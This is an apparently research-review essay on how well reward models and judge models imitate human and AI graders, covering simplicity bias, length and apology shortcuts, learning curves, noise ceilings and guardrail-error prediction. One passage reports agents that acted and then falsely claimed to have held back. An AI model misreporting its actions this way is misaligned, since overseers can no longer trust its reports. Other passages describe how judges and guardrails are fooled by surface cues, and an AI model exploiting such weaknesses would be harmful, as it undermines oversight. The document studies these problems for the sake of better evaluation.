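These results support an argument that ordinary training should be enough to imitate real graders:

1. Real verdicts follow rules that are simple, in the sense of having short descriptions or low sensitivity.
2. Neural networks favor functions that are simple in the same sense.
3. Therefore, a network will find a close match to the grader's rule from a practical number of verdicts.

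The evidence for step 1 comes mainly from studies of other kinds of judgment, such as estimates based on a few supplied cues. Extending step 1 to safety verdicts is an inference, although it fits the high accuracy of models on moral questions that people find clear. Researchers have measured step 2 directly, but on toy functions, images, number sequences and film reviews, so extending it to safety reward models is also an inference. A developer can test step 3 without settling the first two, by training imitators on more and more verdicts and measuring how often they disagree with the grader.

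The argument depends heavily on "simple" having the same sense in steps 1 and 2. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so we can call any predictor biased toward simplicity by its own measure. Step 2 is therefore informative only if we choose the measure independently of the network's behavior, and step 1 has to hold for that same measure. Sensitivity meets the first condition, and we could estimate it for human graders by making small edits to answers and asking for new verdicts.

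Noise also affects what counts as a practical number. The formula given earlier for short rules guarantees a 5% disagreement rate from about 139,000 verdicts for a rule of 10,000 bits, but it assumes that some short rule fits every verdict. Goldblum and colleagues use a version that allows for errors in the verdicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule's error on new verdicts exceeds its error on the m training verdicts by at most

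√((ℓ ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2m),

where ℓ is the length of the rule in bits. To keep this gap below 5% for the same rule, we need about 1.4 million verdicts, or ten times as many. These are guarantees for the worst case, and a network may do much better. But they show that a short rule does not by itself mean that 100,000 noisy human verdicts will be enough.

### When a cheap cue goes with approval

Simplicity bias can also make an imitator worse. If people usually approve of longer answers because they are more thorough, a network may learn to reward length instead, because length is much easier to compute and the two rules agree on most of the training data.

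Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when this will happen. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data, which consists of

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average extra bits per label),

where N is the number of labels. The extra bits are those we need because the rule predicts the labels less well than the best possible rule. With few labels, the first term matters most and a cheap cue wins. With more labels, a better but more complicated rule eventually becomes worth its cost.

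For example, suppose the grader's real rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and a cue takes 100 bits. The grader flags half of all answers, and the cue matches its verdict on 90% of them. Relying on the cue adds about 0.47 bits per verdict to the description, so the real rule gives the shorter description after 9,900 / 0.47, or about 21,000 verdicts. If the cue matches 99% of the time, this takes about 123,000 verdicts.

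Noise makes the problem much worse. If the grader also records the wrong verdict 20% of the time, the cue that matches its settled opinion 99% of the time predicts 79.4% of the recorded verdicts, while the real rule predicts 80%. This gap is so small that the real rule doesn't overtake the cue until there are about 840,000 verdicts. A network trained on 100,000 human preferences could easily learn the cue instead of the rule.

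Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits. The correct label depended on whether the digit was small or large, but the digit's color often indicated it too. The features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the way the theory predicted.

More data did not always help. Each image also had a watermark from one of several sources, and a network with enough data could learn to use the watermarks to identify the source and improve its predictions. That rule was complicated and accurate, but it could fail on images from a new source. Similarly, if some language models usually write better answers than others, a reward model might learn to recognize which model wrote an answer. It would then have no reliable basis for grading answers from a new model.

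When two rules fit the training data equally well, the network's bias determines which one it learns. Vasudeva and colleagues showed this with artificial sentences whose labels could be predicted perfectly from either a few highly informative words or the balance of many common words. They made the first rule less sensitive in one dataset and the second less sensitive in another, and a small transformer learned the less sensitive rule both times. To check this in the first dataset, they replaced the informative words with words that pointed to the opposite label, and accuracy fell to zero. A grader who used the balance of common words would have agreed with this transformer on all the training data but disagreed with it on every altered sentence.

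Researchers have found shortcuts of this kind in reward models. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three settings in which RLHF made a language model's answers longer. They traced this mainly to the reward models, which had easily learned to associate length with approval from the preference data. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. The Anthropic reward models that preferred a fluent but wrong account of US elections to an honest "I don't know" may be another example.

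However, these findings don't all show errors of imitation, because people may have the same biases. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. A reward model that makes this mistake only when its human grader would is imitating the grader accurately.

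A developer can separate the two by editing answers, for instance by padding some with repetition, and asking both the grader and the imitator to judge them again. If only the imitator raises its scores, it has learned a shortcut. If both do, the grader itself favors long answers.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial cues, so a small network that performs surprisingly well may reveal a shortcut in the dataset. For graders, this is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because their rules might really be simple. A small network that predicts 75% of safety verdicts could have found either a shortcut or most of the grader's actual rule. Only inputs for which the shortcut and the rule predict different verdicts can show which one it found.

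The bias causes a different problem when the imitator's inputs are noisier than the grader's. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on examples with some features randomly flipped, but with labels that still depended on the original features. The transformers did well on majority votes and odd-count rules, but typically failed to recover randomly chosen rules on a few features. For those rules, they did almost as well as possible on the corrupted inputs but made mistakes on clean ones.

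For example, suppose a grader flags an answer only if it has all three of a set of features, each present half the time, and the imitator misreads each feature 25% of the time. Even when the imitator sees all three, the grader flagged the answer only 0.75³ = 42% of the time, so the imitator's best prediction is to approve everything. Peters and colleagues argue that the best rule for corrupted inputs is usually no more sensitive than the true rule and often less sensitive, so a bias toward low sensitivity makes the true rule harder to recover.

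### What pretraining changes

Most reward models start from pretrained language models, so some rules are much simpler for them than for a network with random weights. Marty and colleagues note that description length depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm's prior knowledge can make some rules shorter to describe.

Written in terms of individual letters and words, the rule "flag anything that would help someone build a weapon" would need an account of chemistry, engineering and ordinary language, perhaps a million bits long. By the formula for noiseless verdicts, learning it with at most 5% error could take about 14 million verdicts. If a pretrained model already represents a million concepts and this rule is one of them, identifying it takes only 20 bits, and about 340 verdicts would be enough. The true figures are unknown, and a real model's concepts would not match the grader's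 exactly, but the example shows how large the effect of pretraining could be.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models need only short adjustments to learn a new task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa to recognize when two sentences have the same meaning. They let training choose just 200 numbers, which determined the changes to the model's hundreds of millions of weights. The model reached 90% of the performance of full training, which adjusts every weight independently.

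If each number needs 16 bits, the adjustment takes 3,200 bits to describe. Learning a safety rule of that length with the same 5% guarantee would require about 44,000 noiseless verdicts, roughly the size of the first batches of Anthropic's comparisons. This experiment did not address whether safety rules need adjustments of a similar length.

Pretraining can also help a network avoid shortcuts. In the earlier example with noiseless verdicts, the learner used a cue that matched the grader 99% of the time instead of the real rule until it had seen about 123,000 verdicts. If pretraining shortens the real rule's description from 10,000 bits to 1,000 and the cue's stays at 100, the learner switches to the real rule after about 11,000 verdicts.

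But pretraining also makes other concepts easy to learn, including some that are close to the grader's rule but not identical to it. Suppose a company tells its graders to flag any answer that states a dose of a prescription drug, even if the dose is correct and the answer is helpful. A pretrained model already represents fairly well what people ordinarily consider harmful. If that concept matches the graders' verdicts on 99% of the training data, the model may learn it instead of the policy because it is easier. The model would then approve accurate answers about doses that the graders would flag, and a developer who shared the ordinary idea of harm might not notice the mistake.

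## What do reward model learning curves say about human graders?

A learning curve plots an imitator's accuracy on unseen verdicts against the number of verdicts it was trained on. Developers can plot one without knowing what rule the grader follows, so these curves are the most direct evidence we have on whether human graders resemble the hard-to-learn functions studied in learning theory.

### Curves for three known graders

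For the warning-sign version of the toy grader, the learning curve climbs from 50% accuracy to nearly 100% within a few hundred verdicts, because a tally of about 200 verdicts almost always separates the five warning signs from the other 15 features. If the grader records the wrong verdict 20% of the time, the tally needs about 2.8 times as many verdicts, and the curve levels off at the noise ceiling of 80%.

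For a pseudorandom function with a long key, the curve stays flat at 50% for as long as anyone can afford to continue it.

For the odd-count version, the curve is flat and then jumps. Suppose the learner knows that the rule is an odd count over some of the 20 features and uses algebra to find which ones. After 10 non-redundant verdicts, it can work out the verdict on only one new output in 1,024 and must guess the rest, so its accuracy is 50.05%. Its accuracy rises to 62.5% after 18 such verdicts, 75% after 19, and 100% after 20. Neural networks can behave similarly during training, as Panigrahi and colleagues' teacher network did on a parity (odd-count) rule.

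A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a grader is unlearnable, because the jump could be just beyond the last point. A curve that rises steadily from the start is easier to interpret, since neither a pseudorandom function nor a large parity would produce one.

### The curves of 2020 to 2022

The best-documented curves for human preferences are several years old, and the models behind them were weak by current standards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained seven reward models at OpenAI to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had people compare long answers from a model that could search the web and cite what it found. Each comparison took about ten minutes. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness data.

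| Study | Training comparisons | Points gained per doubling of data | Points gained per doubling of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Nakano and colleagues | up to about 16,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness only | up to about 90,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In all three studies, accuracy rose by one or two points each time the data doubled. This is much slower than the warning-sign curve, but not flat.

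One possible explanation is that people apply many small rules, some of which come up much more often than others. Suppose an imitator needs 100 examples to learn a rule and guesses until then. Suppose also that rules that come up once in every 100 to 200 outputs together decide 2% of all verdicts, those that come up once in every 200 to 400 decide another 2%, and so on. Each doubling of the data would then add one percentage point of accuracy. The curve would rise slowly even if every rule were very simple, because the remaining rules keep getting rarer. Nobody has shown that human graders work this way.

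### How much data would 80% take?

The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted is

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The formula does not give the base of the logarithms, which matters a great deal here. Elsewhere the paper writes log(64) ≈ 4.2, which is true only of natural logarithms.

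A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 72% accuracy when trained on 80,000 comparisons. To reach 80%, the last term has to contribute 0.08, so log(D/80,000) must be 5.33. With natural logarithms, D is then about 17 million. A model with 52 billion parameters, the largest in the study, would need about 22 million comparisons. If the logarithms were base 10, the 100-billion-parameter model would need about 17 billion.

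At Lambert's estimate of $1 to more than $10 per human preference, 17 million comparisons would cost between $17 million and more than $170 million. Making the model larger instead would be even less practical, because with the data fixed at 80,000 comparisons, the formula requires about 9 × 10¹⁵ parameters to reach 80%.

These figures come from extrapolating the formula to about 200 times more data than it was fitted to, so they are only a rough guide. The formula also has no upper limit, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. It may fail well before 80% if the crowdworkers were too inconsistent for any model to predict them that well.

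### Red-team and summarization data

The clean curve is for helpfulness, which is not the most relevant quality for a safety grader. Bai and colleagues found scaling less predictable when they added the harmlessness (red-team) comparisons. They think this is because red-team conversations come from a very different distribution. They also found more consistent trends for either type of data alone than for the mixture, so harmlessness on its own may scale smoothly too. But the formula does not cover harmlessness, and its slope and starting point may differ.

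Models trained mainly to predict verdicts on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting verdicts on the other. This makes sense if the more helpful reply to a dangerous request is usually the one that complies. A model trained on helpfulness verdicts might then get worse at predicting harmlessness verdicts as it got more data, and its learning curve for helpfulness would not show the decline.

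Larger models were less affected by mixing the two kinds of comparison. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. A conflict between the two standards may therefore be partly due to the limitations of small models.

Bai and colleagues also trained their models on OpenAI's summarization data and got quite different curves. Behavior changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and the researchers concluded that no simple formula would fit. They suggest this might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had reported a gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size over a similar range, so the same dataset can give differently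 shaped curves when different teams train on it.

### Larger studies since 2025

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more data than this. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where people had already voted on answers for free. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one and trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters to predict it. Accuracy on new forum votes kept improving with more data and larger models.

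The researchers also tested the models on other people's verdicts and on questions with known answers. They mainly measured loss rather than accuracy, because loss penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident the model is in it.

- On answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- On mathematics, coding and factual questions, only the largest model improved consistently. The smallest did not improve on any of these tests.
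- On the preferences of chatbot users, expert annotators and the language model GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose.

The models had learned from forum voters, so the flat curves in the last result show only that more forum votes stopped helping them predict other graders' preferences, not that those preferences are unlearnable. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. As training continued, their models relied less on length and formatting, while many chatbot users still favored long, formatted answers. After the researchers controlled for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, although more training data still did not help.

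The forum data also directly show the model using length as a shortcut. Very early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly constant, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. This fits the prediction of Marty and colleagues that a network first relies on a simple cue and learns a more complicated rule when it has enough data.

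The largest model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a better way to represent preferences. This was a single training run, so we don't know how often such drops happen. No one extrapolating from the first 12 million pairs would have predicted this one, which is another reason to be cautious about extending an older formula to 17 million.

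The same study gives some recent evidence on safety. The researchers trained reward models on three existing preference datasets of very different sizes and tested them on several benchmarks. These are the accuracies for the 72-billion-parameter model without prior training on forum votes:

| Training comparisons | Chatbot users' preferences | Harmlessness (RMB benchmark) | Safety (RewardBench) |
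|---|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 64.8% | 69.4% | 92.0% |
| about 100,000 | 65.1% | 69.6% | 93.5% |
| about 800,000 | 68.1% | 60.5% | 92.1% |

With over a hundred times as much data, the model was only 3.3 points better at predicting chatbot users' judgments, and its accuracy on one harmlessness test fell by nine points. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model did better than the larger one on that test with all three datasets. Each dataset came from different graders, so this isn't a true learning curve. GPT-4 also provided most of the harmlessness labels, which people then checked, so the fall may reflect a difference in standards. But the same model's scores on the two safety benchmarks differ by more than 20 points, so a statement that reward models have learned safety verdicts means little unless it specifies whose verdicts and on which inputs.

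Other recent work suggests that the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much an imitator can learn. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on each of the popular public preference datasets and on all of them combined, and none did as well as a model trained on a carefully selected mixture. Pooling datasets combines graders with different standards, so the pooled learning curve may not resemble the curve for any one grader. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by taking 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a single gold grader, but it measures how much an optimizer gains from the reward model rather than how often the model is right.

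### Agreement between people

An accuracy of 72% is comparable to how often people agree with each other. In the summarization study, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues measured 73% agreement between labelers, counting a comparison as half an agreement when only one labeler was neutral. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their researchers and crowdworkers, although they had not selected workers for agreement.

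An imitator can exceed these figures because they are not noise ceilings. The largest model that Bai and colleagues trained learned only from crowdworkers, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not been trained on. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost the same as the 66.9% agreement between labelers. If labelers are consistent on some pairs of summaries and choose at random on the rest, no model could agree with them more than 66.9% of the time, and this one has almost nothing left to learn. If every pair is equally noisy, the ceiling is about 79%, and the model fails to pick the summary labelers would usually prefer on about 22% of pairs. We can't tell which is true from the two agreement figures.

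The same calculation for the 63% agreement in the Anthropic study gives a ceiling of about 75.5% if the noise is even. In that case, accuracy would never reach 80% with any amount of data, and the formula's predictions would exceed the ceiling at about 850,000 comparisons. But this assumes that researchers and crowdworkers have the same settled opinions. If crowdworkers have their own standards, they may be more predictable than their agreement with researchers suggests. The researchers also excluded comparisons where workers chose the weakest available preference, which probably made the remaining verdicts easier to predict.

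A reward model that nearly matches people on average can still do much worse than they do on some kinds of comparison. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether their reward models and other people preferred the improved version. The larger model did so 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Noise in people's verdicts can't explain this gap of almost 14 points, because other people did much better on the same edits.

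### What a plateau can mean

Suppose an imitator's accuracy levels off at 80%. The grader might follow a simple rule but record the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time. Or it might follow a simple rule on 60% of outputs and a pseudorandom function on the other 40%, where the imitator can only guess, so its accuracy is again 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Both learning curves would level off at the same accuracy, even though only the second grader's verdicts contain a further pattern, which no efficient learner could find.

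Asking each grader the same questions again would distinguish these two cases, because the noisy grader would repeat its verdict 68% of the time and the pseudorandom one 100% of the time. Checking whether the imitator's confidence matches its accuracy would not help, because a model that assigns 50% to every verdict of a pseudorandom grader is perfectly calibrated. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness models were also well calibrated. When a model gave a 70% chance that people would prefer an answer, people preferred it about 70% of the time.

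An imitator's accuracy can plateau even when the grader always repeats its verdicts and its rule is easy to learn. The imitator may lack information the grader used, like the bank records in the earlier example, or it may have the wrong form. Most reward models give each answer a single score and predict that people will tend to prefer the answer with the higher score. Suppose a grader always prefers A to B because it is safer, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of scores can match more than two of these three choices, so accuracy stops at 67%, even though the choices are easy to memorize.

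In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) had people compare short stretches of behavior in a simulated grid world. The usual method assumes that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. The researchers predicted people's choices better by assuming that they prefer the stretch whose decisions were closer to the best possible ones. Some of the usual method's error therefore came from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

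Differences between people can also look like noise. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) models each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many users, the method's predictions improved consistently with more data and larger models, and using more than six shared functions helped little. If this holds for safety verdicts, part of the apparent noise ceiling for a group of graders would disappear if the imitator's input identified the grader.

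### What the curves rule out

The curves show that the people in these studies were not computing anything like a pseudorandom function on most ordinary outputs. An imitator's accuracy puts a rough limit on how much of their grading could be pseudorandom. If the imitator is right 72% of the time, all its errors could fall on a pseudorandom part, where it guesses and is wrong half the time. That part could then cover at most 56% of outputs. If noise alone limits accuracy to 80% on the rest, the pseudorandom part could cover at most about 27%, because noise already accounts for some of the errors.

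These limits are generous, and there is no evidence that the hard part exists. Each additional point of accuracy lowers the first limit by two points, and the steady gains from more data show that some earlier errors came from rules a network could learn. The curves also rule out a single large parity as the rule for ordinary verdicts, because accuracy would then have stayed near 50% until it jumped.

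The evidence does not support the stronger claim that reward models have already learned everything predictable about human verdicts. Supporting it would require a reliable estimate of the noise ceiling, which most of these datasets cannot provide. The evidence also does not support applying the helpfulness formula to safety verdicts.

### One input in a million

Even a curve that rose to 99.9% accuracy would not cover the inputs that worry safety researchers most. If a grader were pseudorandom on only one output in a million, rather than the 1% in the earlier example, an imitator's average accuracy would fall by at most 0.00005 percentage points. Nakano and colleagues set aside about 5,500 comparisons for evaluation, and a test set of that size would have a 0.55% chance of including at least one such output.

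Much larger regions can also go unnoticed. With 5,500 test verdicts and an accuracy of about 72%, chance alone moves measured accuracy by about 0.6 points in either direction. If the noise ceiling is 80%, a region that contains 2% of outputs and on which the imitator guesses would reduce accuracy by the same amount. Accuracy can also vary between ordinary parts of the input source. Bai and colleagues found that their models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers had high scores. This may be because good answers are harder to tell apart or because the training data contained few of them.

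A random test set would need about 3 million verdicts, at a cost of between $3 million and more than $30 million, to have a 95% chance of including at least one output from the one-in-a-million region. A wrong prediction on that one output would look like ordinary noise. Yet a service that gave 100 million answers a day would produce about 100 from this region, even if nobody was looking for them.

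The rule in that region could be as simple as "flag any answer that names this one chemical," which is not cryptographically hard to learn. If an imitator needs 100 examples to learn the rule and only one output in a million provides one, random sampling will take about 100 million verdicts to supply them. A developer who knew about the rule could write 100 examples in an afternoon, and a pretrained model might need far fewer.

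## Are trained judges easier to imitate than people?

Learning curves for human graders are hard to interpret because people contradict themselves and every verdict costs money. Judge models are more consistent and cheaper to query, so having one model imitate another might show more clearly how learnable a grader's rule is.

### Repeatable and cheap

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how consistently 11 judge models decide which of two answers is safer. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. On repeated runs, the judges changed 0% to 5.7% of their verdicts. Even for the least consistent judge, GPT-4 Turbo, this implies a noise ceiling of roughly 94% to 97%, compared with 68% to 80% for the people who repeated their choices between chatbot answers after three days. The changes seem to come from comparisons where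 the judge has almost no preference, so tiny numerical differences between runs tip the verdict.

Users can't always remove the randomness, because some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, don't let them set the temperature. But a developer can ask such a judge the same question several times and train the imitator on the majority verdict. If the judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts matches that verdict 99% of the time. Five independent attempts are much harder to get from a person, who may remember the earlier ones.

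Judge models are also cheaper than people, though not always by much. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for grading search results in which an 8-billion-parameter model imitates OpenAI's much larger o3. A verdict from o3 costs 92 times as much as one from the imitator, and a human verdict costs at least 154 times as much. o3 may therefore cost more than half as much as a person, and a developer who wants tens of millions of verdicts a day has a strong reason to imitate o3.

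A judge and its imitator also tend to be transformers pretrained on similar text, so the imitator may already represent many of the concepts the judge uses.

### What the verdicts leave out

Many judge models reason at length before answering, which makes them harder to imitate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small language models whether solutions to various problems were correct, limiting replies to 10 tokens in one condition and 8,192 in another. On a test about ambiguous pronouns, the longer limit raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 71% to 95%, so it must have changed at least 23% of the verdicts. An imitator that answers immediately would have to reach the same verdicts without that reasoning. On mathematics, however, 8 of the 13 models tested under both limits did better with the shorter one.

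Hidden prompts strongly affect some judges and barely affect others. Laddha and colleagues found that an instruction to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%, while none of their six alternative instructions changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by more than 0.2 points under the 10-token limit. An imitator can learn the effects of a fixed prompt from the judge's verdicts, but if the developer later edits the prompt, the judge changes immediately and the imitator doesn't.

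Tools can give a judge information that its imitator lacks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents know when not to act, for example when an instruction to send money lacks a required check. GPT-5.4 read each agent's final message and judged whether the agent had held back. For tasks that could change something, a program also searched the log of the agent's actions for forbidden steps. In 115 runs, an agent acted and then claimed to have held back, and the program kept 98 of these runs from counting as successes. An imitator that saw only the final messages would have little chance of reproducing those 98 verdicts.

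### Judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

The first large imitation experiments date from 2023. In *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), GPT-4 compared pairs of answers from 11 language models, scoring each answer and explaining the scores. The researchers used 100,000 of these judgments to train imitators with 7 billion to 33 billion parameters, and kept another 5,000 for testing. They reported that the imitators agreed with GPT-4 over 90% of the time, and noted that the highest agreement between people on a well-known chatbot test was 82%.

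The researchers checked and relabeled the test set to match human preferences, so the 90% does not measure imitation alone. The imitators also favored whichever answer came first until the researchers trained them on both orders. They judged poorly if they were trained without a reference answer and then given one, or the reverse.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four such judges outside their training data and compared them with a later version of GPT-4 on test sets that had their own correct answers. The table shows results for the smallest JudgeLM model. The last column follows from the other two, because the share of items on which two judges disagree must be at least the difference in their accuracy.

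| Test set | JudgeLM-7B correct | GPT-4 correct | Disagreement, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test set | 82.4% | 84.2% | 1% |
| Conversations with several turns (MT-Bench) | 48.7% | 66.9% | 18% |
| Safety comparisons (SALAD-Bench) | 82.5% | 98.8% | 16% |
| Following instructions, ordinary pairs (LLMBar) | 62.0% | 93.5% | 31% |
| Following instructions, misleading pairs (one LLMBar set) | 26.1% | 76.6% | 50% |

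On its own test set, the imitator reproduced verdicts, most of them from the older version of GPT-4, nearly as well as the newer version did. In the misleading pairs, the worse answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. The imitator chose the worse answer in about three quarters of these pairs, while GPT-4 usually chose the better one. The training data presumably contained too few such pairs to distinguish GPT-4's rule from a preference for the answer that looks better.

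Huang and colleagues also trained three imitators of their own, one with a different design from the other two. The imitators' judgments matched each other's with F1 scores of 83 to 85 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score out of 100), but matched GPT-4's with only 64 to 65. We would expect this if networks with similar biases all learned the same simpler substitute for GPT-4's rule. Agreement among imitators is therefore poor evidence that any of them has copied the grader.

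The imitators' confidence was more useful. When the researchers used GPT-4 for the comparisons where an imitator was least confident and kept the imitator's judgments for the rest, the combination was about as accurate as GPT-4 alone, at half the cost. This also worked on test sets unlike the training data, so the imitator's confidence was lower on at least some of the cases it had not learned.

### Imitating a 2025 model

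Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How2Everything*. They asked GPT-5 whether a set of instructions, such as how to sell a share of an apartment, contained a mistake serious enough to stop someone from reaching the goal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of new cases.

Some of the remaining 9.5% may be randomness in GPT-5 rather than failed imitation. The task was also easier to imitate than general safety grading, because the judge answered one defined question and had a reference set of instructions to compare against. The new result is therefore close to the one from 2023, with a much stronger judge and a similar number of verdicts. It doesn't show whether the newer imitator would do better than the older ones on unfamiliar or misleading inputs.

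The published figures also don't show how much of the agreement came from training on the verdicts. A pretrained model may agree with a judge fairly often before it has seen any verdicts. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 matched 72.6% of the labels on JudgeLM's test set without special training, only ten points below the imitator trained on 100,000 verdicts. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the verdicts contributed much less than the imitator's overall agreement implies. A fairer test would compare the same model's agreement before and after training.

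### When separately built judges agree

If judges from different companies agree without imitating each other, their rule may be easy to find. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) compared five judges, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, on whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They agreed on most pairs. The judge used for training also matched human labels on 174 of 188 examples (92.6%). GPT-5.4 came closer to human labels in Liu and colleagues' work, differing from the majority of three people on only 4 of 200 messages.

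In both cases, the judge answered a narrow question. The prompt for GPT-5.4 also listed what does and does not count as holding back in eight kinds of situation, and specified whether the agent was supposed to act. Researchers had revised the prompt over three rounds of comparison with human labels.

With looser questions, separately built judges can differ widely. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) asked two judges to look for made-up content in 1,000 summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported some in 25.5% of them and GPT-5.2 in none. But this disagreement doesn't make either judge hard to imitate. An imitator could match all of GPT-5.2's verdicts on these summaries by never reporting made-up content.

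Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. They agree on 82% of cases if their mistakes are independent and on every case if their mistakes are identical, but their accuracy is the same either way. Judges trained on the same web pages, the same public preference data or each other's answers are likely to share some mistakes.

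Laddha and colleagues' results help show how large this effect is. They tested 16 small models against a program that checks whether a solution reaches the correct answer. The best model agreed with the program 89.55% of the time, although the top models managed only 76% to 80% on the hardest test of everyday reasoning. The researchers then had the top models vote in groups of three. The best group's majority was right 89.61% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. If the group's members had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

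Shared training data is probably not the only reason, since some questions are hard for any small model, and when the checking program is wrong, every correct judge appears to make the same mistake. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how well small models imitate large judges, because the program sets the right answer and the models could see a reference solution. In a separate test, the small models graded conversations without an answer to check against, and the researchers compared their scores with those of two much larger models. The highest rank correlation was only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. The model that was best at checking solutions reached 0.21.

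Shared training helps a developer who wants a cheap copy of a judge, because the imitator starts with much of what it needs. But it also makes agreement between judges weaker evidence about people, who did not learn their standards from the same data.

### Safety judges and surface features

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant collected 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and toxicity, and had three trained people compare the safety of each pair. The 11 judge models they tested agreed with the human majority on only 62% to 71% of pairs. On self-harm, no model reached 60% agreement. The human annotators had detailed written guidance that the models didn't receive, which may explain part of the gap.

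The researchers also gave the judges pairs of nearly identical answers, in which one answer began with an apology for being unable to respond. In one example, the apology came before a series of tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with secret chemicals. Both answers contained the same harmful material, so a good judge should have called them equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the answer with the apology, by a margin of 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o preferred it by 83 points. Cohere's Command R preferred the answer without the apology by 49 points.

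GPT-4 Turbo and Command R must therefore have given opposite verdicts on at least 46% of these comparisons. An imitator of one would predict the other's verdicts very poorly here, but each could still be easy to imitate, because "prefer the answer that apologizes" is a very simple rule. A learner will find that rule only if the training pairs include harmful answers that apologize.

The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models and had different content. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers changed how often it won by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers had an effect of up to 29 points. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably less affected by such changes. A panel of three judges chosen for their opposing biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it.

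These judges are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. The experiment also relied on the assumption that an apology makes no difference to safety, rather than on human comparisons of the edited answers. Most people would probably not be fooled by an apology, but we would need their verdicts to know how often the judges disagreed with them.

### Predicting a guardrail's errors

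A guardrail is a model that screens messages and blocks those it considers dangerous. Another model that could predict when a guardrail is wrong might seem to have learned how the guardrail works. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to predict the errors of three guardrails on 13 public datasets of harmful and harmless inputs. They gave the predictor each input and the guardrail's verdict, but no access to the guardrail's internals. They tested it on one dataset at a time, using only the other twelve to prepare it.

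Always trusting the weakest guardrail would be right on 58% of inputs. GPT-5.4, given ten labeled examples, correctly predicted whether to trust it 84% of the time. But results varied a lot between datasets. For another guardrail, Qwen3Guard, the same method improved on always trusting it for only 6 of the 13 datasets, and different predictors often failed on the same datasets.

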